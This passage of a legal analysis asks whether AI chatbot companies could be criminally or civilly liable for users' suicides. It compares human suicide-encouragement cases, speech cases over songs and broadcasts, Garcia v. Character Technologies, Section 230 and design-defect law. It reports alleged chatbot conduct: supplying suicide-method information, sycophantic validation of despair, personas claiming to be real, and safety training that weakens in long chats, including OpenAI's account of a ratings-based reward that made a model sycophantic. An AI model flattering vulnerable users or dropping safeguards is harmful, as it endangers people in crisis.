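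The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder. It treated the woman as the means by which he had tried to kill her, because his deception hid from her that she would be ending her life. Lawyers call this indirect perpetration. The court said that whether someone who deceives a suicidal person becomes a killer in this way depends on the kind and extent of the person's mistake.

The woman did not understand that she would die, whereas most of the users in the chatbot cases presumably did. A closer parallel would be a user with delusions who no longer understands that death is final, and whose chatbot agrees with him. Even then, neither the language model that generates the falsehood nor the company that runs it would have done quite the same thing as the man in *Sirius*, who knew the truth and used the woman's ignorance to try to kill her.

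### People and chatbots compared

The table compares these four defendants with the chatbots in the lawsuits. The last column combines allegations from several cases, and no single user experienced everything in it.

| | Carter | Melchert-Dinkel | You | *Sirius* defendant | Chatbot, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Recklessness was enough | Intended to assist | Admitted a crime of recklessness | Intended to kill | No sign that a company wanted a user to die |
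| Knowledge of the danger | Knew of past attempts and the one under way | Found people on suicide websites | Knew he was depressed, according to prosecutors | Created the danger on purpose | Software flagged messages, but perhaps no employee read them |
| Personal bond | Girlfriend and confidant | Stranger posing as a friend | Girlfriend | Trusted guide | User became attached or dependent |
| Duration | About two years, with intense pressure in the last two weeks | Under four weeks with Drybrough, a few days with Kajouji | About 18 months | Several years | Often months |
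| Instruction at the decisive moment | Yes, by phone | No | No court decided | Yes, by phone | Disputed or unclear |
| Deception | Not important to the conviction | False identity and false promise to die | Not central | Hid that she would die | False claim to be a therapist, or misleading agreement |
| Ability to summon help | Yes, but she called no one | Courts did not rely on this | Yes, and her lawyers said she did | Yes, but he wanted her to die | Can urge the user to get help; the company could add alerts |

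None of the convictions depended on all of these features. Carter's rested on her knowledge of the danger, her influence over Roy, her instruction after he stopped and her failure to help. Intent and practical instructions were enough to convict Melchert-Dinkel, who had known Drybrough for less than a month. The *Sirius* conviction depended on deception, which did little to help the prosecution of Melchert-Dinkel in Minnesota. So the number of rows a chatbot matches does not determine whether it is guilty.

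Practical instructions are probably the closest parallel. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods. *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (Euronews, November 2026) reports a similar allegation against Google. If a human had intentionally sent instructions to a suicidal person who then used them, Minnesota could prosecute the sender for assisting.

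Users can also form personal bonds with chatbots. Sewell Setzer felt that he had fallen in love with a Character.AI character. Cole (2026) reports in *Tell Everyone* that Austin Gordon, who died at 40, had allegedly come to rely emotionally on ChatGPT. But the bond in *Carter* mattered because Carter knew that it gave her some control over Roy. A user's attachment may give a chatbot as much influence as Carter had, but it does not show that anyone at the company knew about that influence.

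The chatbot cases match Carter's instruction less closely. In the last exchange before Sewell's death, neither he nor the character openly mentioned suicide. Adam Raine's parents allege harmful advice and isolation, but they do not allege that he stopped and ChatGPT ordered him to continue. A June 2026 lawsuit concerns a woman who talked to ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Being present in someone's last hours is an opportunity to influence them, but the decision in *Carter* depended on what Carter did with that opportunity.

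Carter's case is also hard to compare with a chatbot's when the issue is a failure to act. Carter had a duty to help because she had put Roy in danger, and merely failing to notice that someone is suicidal rarely leads to a conviction. Toomey found only one American case in which prosecutors charged a parent over a child's suicide, that of Judith Scruggs in Connecticut, who had missed several warning signs in her 12-year-old son. A court later overturned her conviction on other grounds. A chatbot usually can't call a user's mother, but Moniz also faulted Carter for not telling Roy to stop, which a chatbot could do as easily as she could.

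### "If a person had written this, they would be guilty"

This argument is right that sending text can be a crime. Melchert-Dinkel never met Drybrough, and Carter was miles from Roy when he died. Neither had to be the only cause of the death to be convicted. Suppose an OpenAI employee who knew that Adam Raine was 16 and suicidal had secretly typed the replies that Adam's parents describe. In Minnesota, the employee might well be guilty of assisting a suicide if he meant the information to help Adam die. In Massachusetts, a prosecutor could argue that the replies were reckless even if the employee hadn't wanted Adam to die.

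The employee might still escape conviction. In Massachusetts, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the replies overcame Adam's will, without an instruction like Carter's as evidence. In Minnesota, months of sympathy and agreement would count as encouragement, which the state can no longer punish. The more than 100 referrals to help would also support a claim that the employee had meant well. They would not prove it, though, because Carter had urged Roy to get treatment before she began urging him to die. A jury would need to know when the referrals came and what the employee wrote afterwards.

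A bigger problem with the argument is that the crime requires intent as well as words. Someone might copy a sentence encouraging suicide from a phrasebook in a language he can't read, and send it to a stranger. He would have written what Melchert-Dinkel might have written, but he would not be guilty of intentionally encouraging or assisting a suicide. "If a person had written this" is persuasive because we imagine an ordinary person who understood the message and meant it, and the conclusion depends on that assumption as much as on the words.

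Courts infer intent from what people write, as the Minnesota Court of Appeals did when it rejected Melchert-Dinkel's claim that he had only wanted to watch. This inference is reasonable for a human, who would rarely give a suicidal person detailed instructions without some idea of what they were for. It is much weaker for a language model, which may produce the same reply because it learned to continue text plausibly or to agree with its user. Similar words are therefore not enough to prove that a model had the intent that criminal law requires, and whether a model could ever have such intent is a separate question.

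Carter didn't have to want Roy to die, because recklessness was enough, but a prosecutor still has to show that somebody was reckless. Massachusetts courts consider what the defendant knew, or what a reasonable person with that knowledge would have realised. The employee in the example had read Adam's messages. If a model wrote the replies and no employee read the conversation, a prosecutor can't simply combine the model's words with the knowledge of an imaginary employee who had read Adam's messages.

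Even if the model could be guilty, that would not make the company guilty. Companies can commit crimes, usually through the acts and states of mind of the people who work for them. A Minnesota jury convicted Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation, of assisting a suicide, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016). But that organisation existed partly to guide members who were contemplating suicide, whereas OpenAI can say that its staff wanted ChatGPT to discourage suicide.

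In a 2010 case about the death of a nursing-home resident, Massachusetts's highest court held that a company could be guilty of involuntary manslaughter only if at least one employee was. Prosecutors could not combine several employees' small mistakes to show that the company was reckless. If one OpenAI employee knew that the safeguards were failing, another knew that teenagers were at risk and a third approved the release, their combined knowledge would not be enough to convict the company. The rule protects companies whose staff made only ordinary mistakes, but it also favours companies so large that no one person knows all the relevant facts.

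A prosecutor might do better to examine the company's decisions. If executives knew from tests that a model encouraged suicidal users to kill themselves, and released it anyway, they might have been reckless whether or not the model had a mind. The charge would differ from Carter's because the reckless act would be the release. The prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the release caused a particular death. That could be hard, given that Moniz refused to treat two weeks of Carter's texts as a proven cause.

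The argument can also make companies look less responsible than they are. A person who tells a suicidal friend that his sadness makes sense commits no crime and may even help him. But a product that keeps agreeing with millions of people, including those who are losing hope, might be defective even if no single reply would be criminal coming from a person. To win a civil case, the families don't need to show that ChatGPT resembled Michelle Carter.

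### Criminal investigations of AI companies

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over a user's suicide. Florida has come closest to a criminal case against an AI company, although its main accusation concerns a different kind of death. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges.

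Florida Attorney General Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of facilitating a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Florida's civil suit against the company followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged these people to seek real-world support and that the company had cooperated with police. The article also describes a subpoena from several states over user safety, but doesn't say that it is part of a criminal investigation.

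A case about a shooting would avoid one of the obstacles in *Melchert-Dinkel*. Murder is a crime, so a prosecutor can argue that words that help someone commit it are part of a crime. But the prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and the company could blame the gunman, whose guilt would be far easier to prove than its own.

*Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that in September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties, including heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. He may doubt that existing law is enough to convict a company, or he may want stronger penalties. Florida already treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, so his proposal might also apply to suicides. That would depend on how the legislature defined a crime by a chatbot, especially whose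 intention, if anyone's, a prosecutor would have to prove.

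## Earlier claims over songs, games and broadcasts, and free speech

Carter and Melchert-Dinkel wrote to particular people, whereas musicians and publishers address large audiences of strangers. American families who sued over a death they blamed on a published work have usually lost. Chatbot companies would like to be treated the same way as those earlier defendants, and Character Technologies compared its case to a 1980s suit over an Ozzy Osbourne song, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Whether the comparison works depends on why the earlier families lost, and judges gave several different reasons.

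### A song, a game and a magazine article

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with emotional problems who abused alcohol, died by suicide in 1984 while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and CBS Records, alleging that one song presented suicide as the only way out and that Osbourne sang to troubled young fans as if he were speaking to each of them. CBS's lawyers replied that Osbourne was no more responsible for his listeners' reactions than Shakespeare was for reactions to Hamlet's soliloquy (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The trial judge dismissed the suit.

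In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), Justice Croskey upheld the dismissal, mainly on free speech grounds. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, a state may punish someone for advocating lawless action only if the speech is directed at producing that action imminently and is likely to do so. Croskey found neither intent nor likelihood. He thought the lyrics did not command anyone to do anything at a particular time, and that reasonable people understand lyrics as figurative. McCollum was not playing the disputed song when he died. Croskey applied the same protection to civil damages because the fear of paying them can inhibit artists even more than the fear of prosecution.

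Croskey added that the parents would have lost even without the First Amendment. California judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care partly by weighing the foreseeability of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Prevention here would have meant restricting artists, so he required a very high degree of foreseeability, and he held that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this suicide. He also saw no close connection between the death and music Osbourne had recorded years earlier, but he considered that connection in deciding whether there was a duty. The suit ended before anyone gave evidence, so no court decided whether McCollum would have lived if he had never heard the records.

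In 1992 the Supreme Court left in place rulings that protected Osbourne in two similar suits from Georgia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). The Court gave no reasons, so its refusal to hear the cases sets no precedent.

Johnny Burnett, a devoted player of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, died by suicide in 1987. His mother, Sheila Watters, sued, claiming that the game had taken over his mind. The trial judge ruled in a *Memorandum Opinion* that the First Amendment protected the game's printed material, and Watters appealed. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc*, Judge Nelson (1990) declined to decide the constitutional question because he thought her suit failed under Kentucky's ordinary negligence law.

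The judges found no mention of suicide in the booklets, and Watters offered no real evidence that the publisher, TSR, knew of any danger. Nelson reasoned that TSR could hardly have foreseen Johnny's death if his own mother had not. He also held that the suicide was a superseding cause as a matter of law. He doubted that the game was a factual cause, writing that there was "no way of knowing" whether Johnny would have lived if he had not played.

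The argument about Johnny's mother would be weak if a chatbot company made it. TSR knew nothing about Johnny that she didn't, but a chatbot company may have stored on its servers what a teenager hid from everyone at home, as the Raines allege of OpenAI.

The magazine case is more troubling, because a jury had sided with the family. Troy D., 14, read an article about a dangerous sexual practice in *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine. He tried it and died, apparently by accident rather than suicide. The trial judge dismissed the claims for negligence and product liability and let jurors consider only whether the article had incited Troy. They awarded his mother and the friend who found him a total of $182,000.

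The appeals court reversed. Judge Rubin (1987), in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc*, accepted that Troy had read the article just beforehand and that no psychological abnormality explained his reaction. But the article contained at least ten warnings, and Rubin held that it did not amount to advocating the practice, let alone inciting anyone to try it. No court tried the negligence claim, so the case did not settle the question of foreseeability. It does suggest that a publisher can escape liability even if its words probably contributed to a death. Rubin wrote that the protection of speech rests on confidence that its benefits outweigh the harm it can do.

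Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because the family had not appealed against the dismissal of its other claims. She protested that no federal court had held that death is "a legitimate price to pay for freedom of speech". She would have let states award damages for harm that pornography directly causes. She modelled this approach on a Supreme Court decision that gave a credit report less free-speech protection because it concerned private business and contributed little to public debate.

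The First Amendment also prevented families from recovering anything in two television cases listed by The Volokh Conspiracy. An 11-year-old partly blinded himself copying a stunt from the *Mickey Mouse Club*, and a 13-year-old died copying one from *The Tonight Show*.

### Two cases that went the other way

In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car and offered cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers followed him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing the man inside. A jury awarded his wife and children $300,000.

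Justice Mosk upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975). It was foreseeable that young listeners would race each other, and the disc jockey had already noticed cars following him from stop to stop. The teenagers' recklessness didn't break the chain of causation, because the risk of that recklessness was what made the contest careless. The Restatement's approach to suicide, described earlier, uses the same reasoning. Mosk rejected the free speech defence in a few lines, writing that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because someone inflicts it with words. He also noted that KHJ could have entertained its listeners and sold advertising with a safer contest.

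*Rice v. Paladin* concerned a 130-page manual for contract killers. James Perry used it to prepare for three murders he committed for pay in 1993 (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, "Rice v. Paladin Enterprises," 2013). The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. To get a ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded, for that purpose only, facts that made it liable for aiding the murders unless the First Amendment fully protected it.

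The Fourth Circuit ruled against Paladin in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the judges distinguished abstract teaching that violence is right from preparing people to commit it. They held that free speech is no defence for a publisher whose specific purpose is to assist crime, even if it writes for a mass audience, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Because of Paladin's concession, they did not have to decide whether Perry would have committed the murders without the book.

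| Case | Foreseeability | Causation | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCollum* (song) | Not foreseeable | No close connection; factual cause untested | Protected |
| *Watters* (game) | Not foreseeable | Suicide was a superseding cause | Not decided on appeal |
| *Herceg* (article) | Never tried | Judges accepted that he read it just before | Protected |
| *Weirum* (contest) | Foreseeable | Listeners' recklessness did not break the chain | Defence rejected |
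| *Rice* (manual) | Not at issue | Conceded for the ruling | Defence rejected |

KHJ repeatedly urged its listeners on during live broadcasts, and Paladin sold exhaustive instructions for a crime. Osbourne and TSR did neither, and *Hustler* surrounded its details with warnings. The driver and the people Perry murdered had no part in the contest or the book, whereas McCollum, Johnny Burnett and Troy died through their own acts. So a family that cites *Weirum* or *Rice* still has to address the user's own choice.

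### Is a chatbot like a song?

The parents in *McCollum* relied on *Weirum*. Croskey distinguished the live contest in *Weirum* from Osbourne's records, which involved no "real time" urging and "no dynamic interaction with" particular listeners. The features he found missing from the records closely resemble those of a chatbot, which replies to one person within seconds, may store what that person wrote months ago, and adapts to them.

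These differences undermine much of what the judges said about foreseeability and closeness. Osbourne couldn't know that McCollum was listening or what state of mind he was in. A chatbot company can use software to check a user's message before the chatbot replies, and the reply may come minutes before a death instead of years. McCollum's parents also had to argue that Osbourne's "you" felt personal to his fans, whereas a chatbot's "you" refers to the user.

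They also weaken one of the main reasons for protecting publishers. A song is the same for everyone, so Osbourne could protect fragile listeners only by withholding it from all the others. Croskey feared that artists would produce only what could not offend or provoke anyone. Nelson made a similar point about the game, which TSR could keep from every fragile player only by not selling it. A chatbot company could stop its model from encouraging a user who has just described a plan to die, and still let a novelist or a philosophy student discuss suicide with it at length. That takes far less speech away from everyone else than banning a song does.

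Liability does restrict some speech, though. Software can't reliably tell a novelist from a person in danger, and some people in danger say they are novelists. A company afraid of paying damages may refuse to help either.

This is why defenders of chatbots emphasise users' rights as well as companies'. People have good reasons to talk about suicide. They may have lost someone, or have suicidal thoughts and nobody else to tell. Croskey observed that the idea of suicide as an acceptable alternative to an unendurable life has a long intellectual tradition, and held that artists are free to advocate it. Speech also keeps its protection when it is private. Melchert-Dinkel wrote to individuals, and the Minnesota Supreme Court still struck down the ban on encouraging suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes one defender of users' rights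 who warned that, if chatbots' output has no protection, a government could forbid them to recognise more than two genders.

A verdict against a company whose chatbot urged a boy to die would be very different from that kind of censorship. But the warning is a good reason for courts not to decide in families' favor by ruling that chatbot output isn't speech, since that ruling would permit the censorship too.

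Personal advice may be a better comparison. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient to take ten times the right dose can't usually avoid a malpractice suit by pointing out that he only spoke. Jones's discussion of credit reports also suggests that a chatbot's reply about whether one user's life is worth living deserves less protection, because it adds little to public debate. But neither comparison quite fits. Doctors have licences and accept a duty to their patients, and if private speech deserved little protection, ordinary conversations between friends would be exposed to lawsuits as well. A court that wanted to hold chatbot companies liable without making friends liable too would probably have to rely on the fact that the companies sell a product and can test it.

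Sewell Setzer was role-playing with characters from a fantasy series, and the company could argue, as Croskey did about lyrics, that reasonable people don't take such lines literally. That is fair for most adults, but his mother alleged that Sewell, at 14, was too immature to understand that the character was not real. Many characters also insist they are real people when users ask, she alleged, whereas Osbourne's listeners could not ask a record whether he meant the lyrics.

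Families would still struggle to satisfy the incitement test. The timing is easier to prove than it was in *McCollum*, since a chatbot's reply can concern what the user does that night. But the speech must also be directed to producing the act, and no company wants its customers to die. *Rice* has the same limitation because the ruling depended on the publisher's purpose. Rubin doubted that *Brandenburg* suited a lone reader, since incitement theory grew out of concern about excited crowds. Although his doubt didn't help Troy's family, it could help a chatbot plaintiff persuade a court to use a different test for a conversation with one person. It is unclear what that test would be.

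*McCollum* also makes things harder for the four families who rely on California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. Croskey held that the defendants did not violate the ban merely by knowing that fragile people would hear the music. The families can argue that a chatbot participates directly in a way that a record can't, but they would still have to prove intent.

### The First Amendment in *Garcia*

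In May 2025, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered these questions without binding precedent on chatbots. She noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had similarly allowed a beer seller to assert the rights of young men who were forbidden to buy its beer.

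The defendants then had to show that the output was speech. They compared it to characters in video games and to posts on social media, but Conway objected that they never explained the resemblance. The First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and it protects a website's selection of posts because selecting is expressive. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones qualify. Barrett asked whether any human had made an expressive choice in that case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this example, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

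She left open whether it was speech, expressly limiting her view to that stage of the case. The defendants could have raised the argument again once there was evidence about how the model worked.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, thought Conway was clearly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is what speech is, and that the real question was who the speaker was. Going by Conway's description of their argument, he partly blamed the defendants. They relied on users' rights and so avoided saying whether they had published the text, a point that could matter in a defamation suit, but they also gave up stronger arguments based on their own right to publish. He was uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive words the listener was allegedly addicted to. He also faulted Conway for ignoring an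 Illinois ruling on claims of addiction to the gaming platform Roblox. That court rejected the claims partly because the First Amendment protects expression that draws people in.

FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argued in a brief that the decision broke with a well-established First Amendment tradition. In its summary of the case, FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and compares AI output to expression people create with any other tool. The group supported Character Technologies' request to appeal immediately, before the case ended. No higher court appears to have reviewed the ruling before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. It remains one trial judge's provisional view, and other judges are free to disagree.

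Goldman seems right that readable sentences are speech in any ordinary sense. There is a tension in Conway's reasoning, because if the rights belong to users, it is hard to see why a human must have chosen the words. A reader can learn from a text or be moved by it however it was produced. FIRE's comparison with tools is less persuasive, because a writer decides what to type on a typewriter, but neither the company nor the user decides exactly what a chatbot will reply.

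A later court could accept that chatbot output is speech and still hold a company liable for it, just as speakers can be liable for fraud or careless medical advice. The court would have to decide how much protection a reply to a suicidal user deserves. It might also avoid that question by focusing on the product's design instead of its content, as Conway partly did, although Goldman considers that distinction illusory.

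### Section 230

Companies may also try a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For example, if one member of an internet forum urges another to die, the family can try to sue that member, but usually not the company that runs the forum.

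A chatbot company has trouble using this defence because nobody else wrote the reply. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The company trained and runs the model that generated the words, so it seems at least partly responsible for creating them.

The company could answer that the model learned from other people's text and was responding to the user's prompt. But a journalist also learns from other people's books and answers an editor's questions, and we still regard her articles as her own. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot copies a passage from a website word for word, because the passage's author provided it.

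Character.AI is a harder case because its users can write and share descriptions of new characters, so a character may be cruel because another user wrote it that way. According to the complaint in *Garcia*, however, these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company would still be responsible for a harmful reply, though the user who wrote the description might share that responsibility.

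The ABA Journal reported that Garcia argued Section 230 did not apply to her case. The defendants relied mainly on other arguments, possibly for a tactical reason. A company that claims a publisher's right to free speech treats the output as its own expression, which conflicts with Section 230's requirement that the output be someone else's. Relying on users' right to receive speech avoids this contradiction, but a company that also invoked Section 230 would still need to identify who else had provided the words.

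## The developer's responsibility for the model's design

Families suing chatbot companies quote the chatbots' replies at length, but they usually allege that the design was at fault, because people at the company chose the design and nobody there wrote the replies. A claim about design also has a better chance of surviving the free speech defence, and it may let a family use strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The disadvantage is that the family has to connect the chatbot's words not only to the death but also to a design decision that engineers or executives made months earlier.

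### Product or service

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have generally declined to treat ideas, images or words as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida separated Megan Garcia's complaints about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about the app's design. In the second group, Garcia alleged that Character Technologies didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent material, and programmed its characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

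She drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

Conway's distinction is harder to apply to Sewell Setzer's case, because the conversations themselves allegedly harmed him. She answered that these were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That seems too generous to the plaintiff. A shop that doesn't check ages may make it possible for a boy to buy a disturbing novel, but that doesn't make the novel's ideas a product defect. Her distinction needs a closer connection between the defect and the harm.

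California judges may not follow her. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees thousands of claims that social media companies addicted children, ruled in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that the platforms are not products, but she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its San Francisco filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the families could lose their strict liability claims. They could still take a negligence claim to a jury, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

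### When the design is a way of talking

Sycophancy is harder to separate from ideas than age checks are, because the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain kinds of things, and there would be no harm if the chatbot didn't say them.

A plaintiff can argue that a model is defective because of how it tends to behave across thousands of conversations, without claiming that any one sentence was unlawful. OpenAI's engineers score and adjust such tendencies, which supports treating them as part of the design. But a magazine can also have a measurable tendency to flatter its readers, and few people would call that a design defect. Eric Goldman raises a related objection to the social media lawsuits. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes his view that a platform's arrangement of other people's posts is a publisher's editorial decision, but disputes that every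 design decision in an app like Instagram should be protected as editorial.

A judge could ask whether the complaint would be the same if the chatbot had expressed the opposite opinion. A sycophantic model agrees with hopeful and despairing users alike, so a family can object to sycophancy without asking the court to suppress a point of view. A family that says a chatbot must never describe suicide as acceptable comes close to asking for that suppression. Complaints about information on methods fall in between, because instructions express little opinion but are plainly content. On this approach, sycophancy is a better design claim than some of the more shocking allegations, even though it looks like the hardest case for Conway's distinction.

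The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative AI system produces the words it does. Neither a plaintiff nor the company can therefore point to the line of code that produced a reply, and the company will have trouble proving that a different design would have produced the same reply.

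### Two tests for a defect

California courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

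The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in mid-2025, rely on both tests. They allege that he talked to ChatGPT for four hours just before his death and that it encouraged him. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they list several safer alternatives, including ending conversations about self-harm and connecting users in crisis to real help.

The consumer-expectations test is simple to apply where the alleged behaviour is blatant. Nobody who starts using a chatbot for homework, as Shamblin and Adam Raine did, expects it to encourage suicide. But consumers have no settled expectations about how a memory feature affects a depressed person's mood over six months. In *Soule*, the case about the broken ankles, the California Supreme Court reserved this test for designs that people can judge from everyday experience. The families will probably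 need the risk-benefit test, and therefore expert witnesses, for their subtler complaints.

The alternative design also has to be one the company could have used when the person was using the product. A 2024 model isn't defective for lacking a safeguard that engineers invented in 2026.

### Sycophancy

OpenAI has described how one of its training choices helped make a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled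 anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's account of the launch would be relevant to a jury in a negligence case. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. The company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

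But Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, and Shamblin died after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. Their families can use the episode to show how ratings may lead to sycophancy and what OpenAI knew about it, but they can't assume that the versions Raine and Shamblin used were equally sycophantic. Each family would have to show that OpenAI's training made its relative's version too agreeable, that this version agreed with him about something that mattered, such as his belief that nothing would improve, and that he would probably have lived if it had disagreed.

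Researchers with the right records might just be able to detect a 10% rise in suicides among ChatGPT users during those days in late April. If about 1,300 users die by suicide each week, as the earlier estimate suggests, about 740 would do so in four days. A 10% rise would add about 74 deaths, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 27. However, ChatGPT had fewer users in April than when OpenAI published the figures behind this estimate, so the real numbers would be smaller and the effect harder to detect. No one appears to have done such a study.

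### A human-like persona

A chatbot can seem human because of specific habits or because of its general warmth. Garcia's complaint describes characters that wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. The evidence about ChatGPT is more about OpenAI's aims. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That could embarrass OpenAI in front of a jury, though a company can see time spent with friends as competition without wanting its customers to have no friends.

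To connect the persona to a user's death, the family has to prove that the human-like features made the user more attached than a plainer chatbot would have, and that the attachment led to the death. The first claim is plausible and partly testable, but the second is the weakest part of the case because attachment alone doesn't explain why someone wanted to die.

In Sewell's case the persona may also have affected the last reply. The chatbot replied in its role as a lover and treated his hint about coming home literally. A design that made characters drop the role when a child seemed to be in danger might have produced a different reply. But the plaintiff would have to show that a feasible system would have detected the hint, perhaps from his earlier messages.

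### Memory

Memory lets a chatbot personalize its replies by bringing up a user's grief at the right moment, but the chatbot can also keep returning to it. OpenAI wrote after the April rollback that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of this happening broadly. That supports a claim about general causation, but a particular family would still need to find remembered details in the harmful replies and show that the replies would have been safer without them.

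Memory itself is hard to call a defect, because OpenAI's later repairs depend on it. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request can look harmless until the model connects it with something the user wrote in another chat. A chatbot with no memory of earlier chats could not make that connection. In May 2026 the company described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and consults when a later conversation raises a serious concern.

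A stronger version of the complaint is that OpenAI's system stored the details that made the user feel understood but failed to use them to protect him. Shamblin's parents allege roughly this, saying that OpenAI accumulated a great deal of information about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT went on validating them. The alternative design would then be a chatbot that stores information about the danger and acts on it, which is much closer to the product OpenAI was selling.

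### Prompts to keep talking

The families also blame design choices that prolong conversations, such as ending replies with another question or an offer of more help. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention" and that ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI's internal measures of success would be better evidence of the company's goal than either side's description.

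Even if a family proves that the developer used closing questions to keep people talking, a single question rarely harms anyone. The family has to argue that hundreds of them kept the user talking for hours he would otherwise have spent asleep or with other people, and that this contributed to his death. The questions may instead have been harmful mainly because of what the chatbot said later in the conversation. If a chatbot becomes less safe as a conversation grows, a design that prolongs conversations increases the danger even when every question is friendly and harmless.

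### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI also said that its filters had sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and so failed to block replies.

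Of the alleged defects, the weakening of safeguards has the clearest causal chain. A family has to show that OpenAI released a model whose safeguards became less reliable over long conversations, that they failed in this conversation, and that the resulting reply contributed to the death. The company's statement supports the first point in general terms. A family can use the chat log to show the second if ChatGPT refused a question in January and answered the same one in April. The third is also fairly concrete if the answer contained practical information that the user then relied on.

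It also changes how a jury might view the hundred or so times ChatGPT referred Adam to help, because a model with this defect would make such referrals early on.

But the statement doesn't specify how often safeguards failed or after how many messages. It also doesn't show that conversation length caused them to fail in Adam's case. A user may get a dangerous answer late in a conversation because he has finally found a wording that could have worked on the first day.

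### Later fixes as evidence

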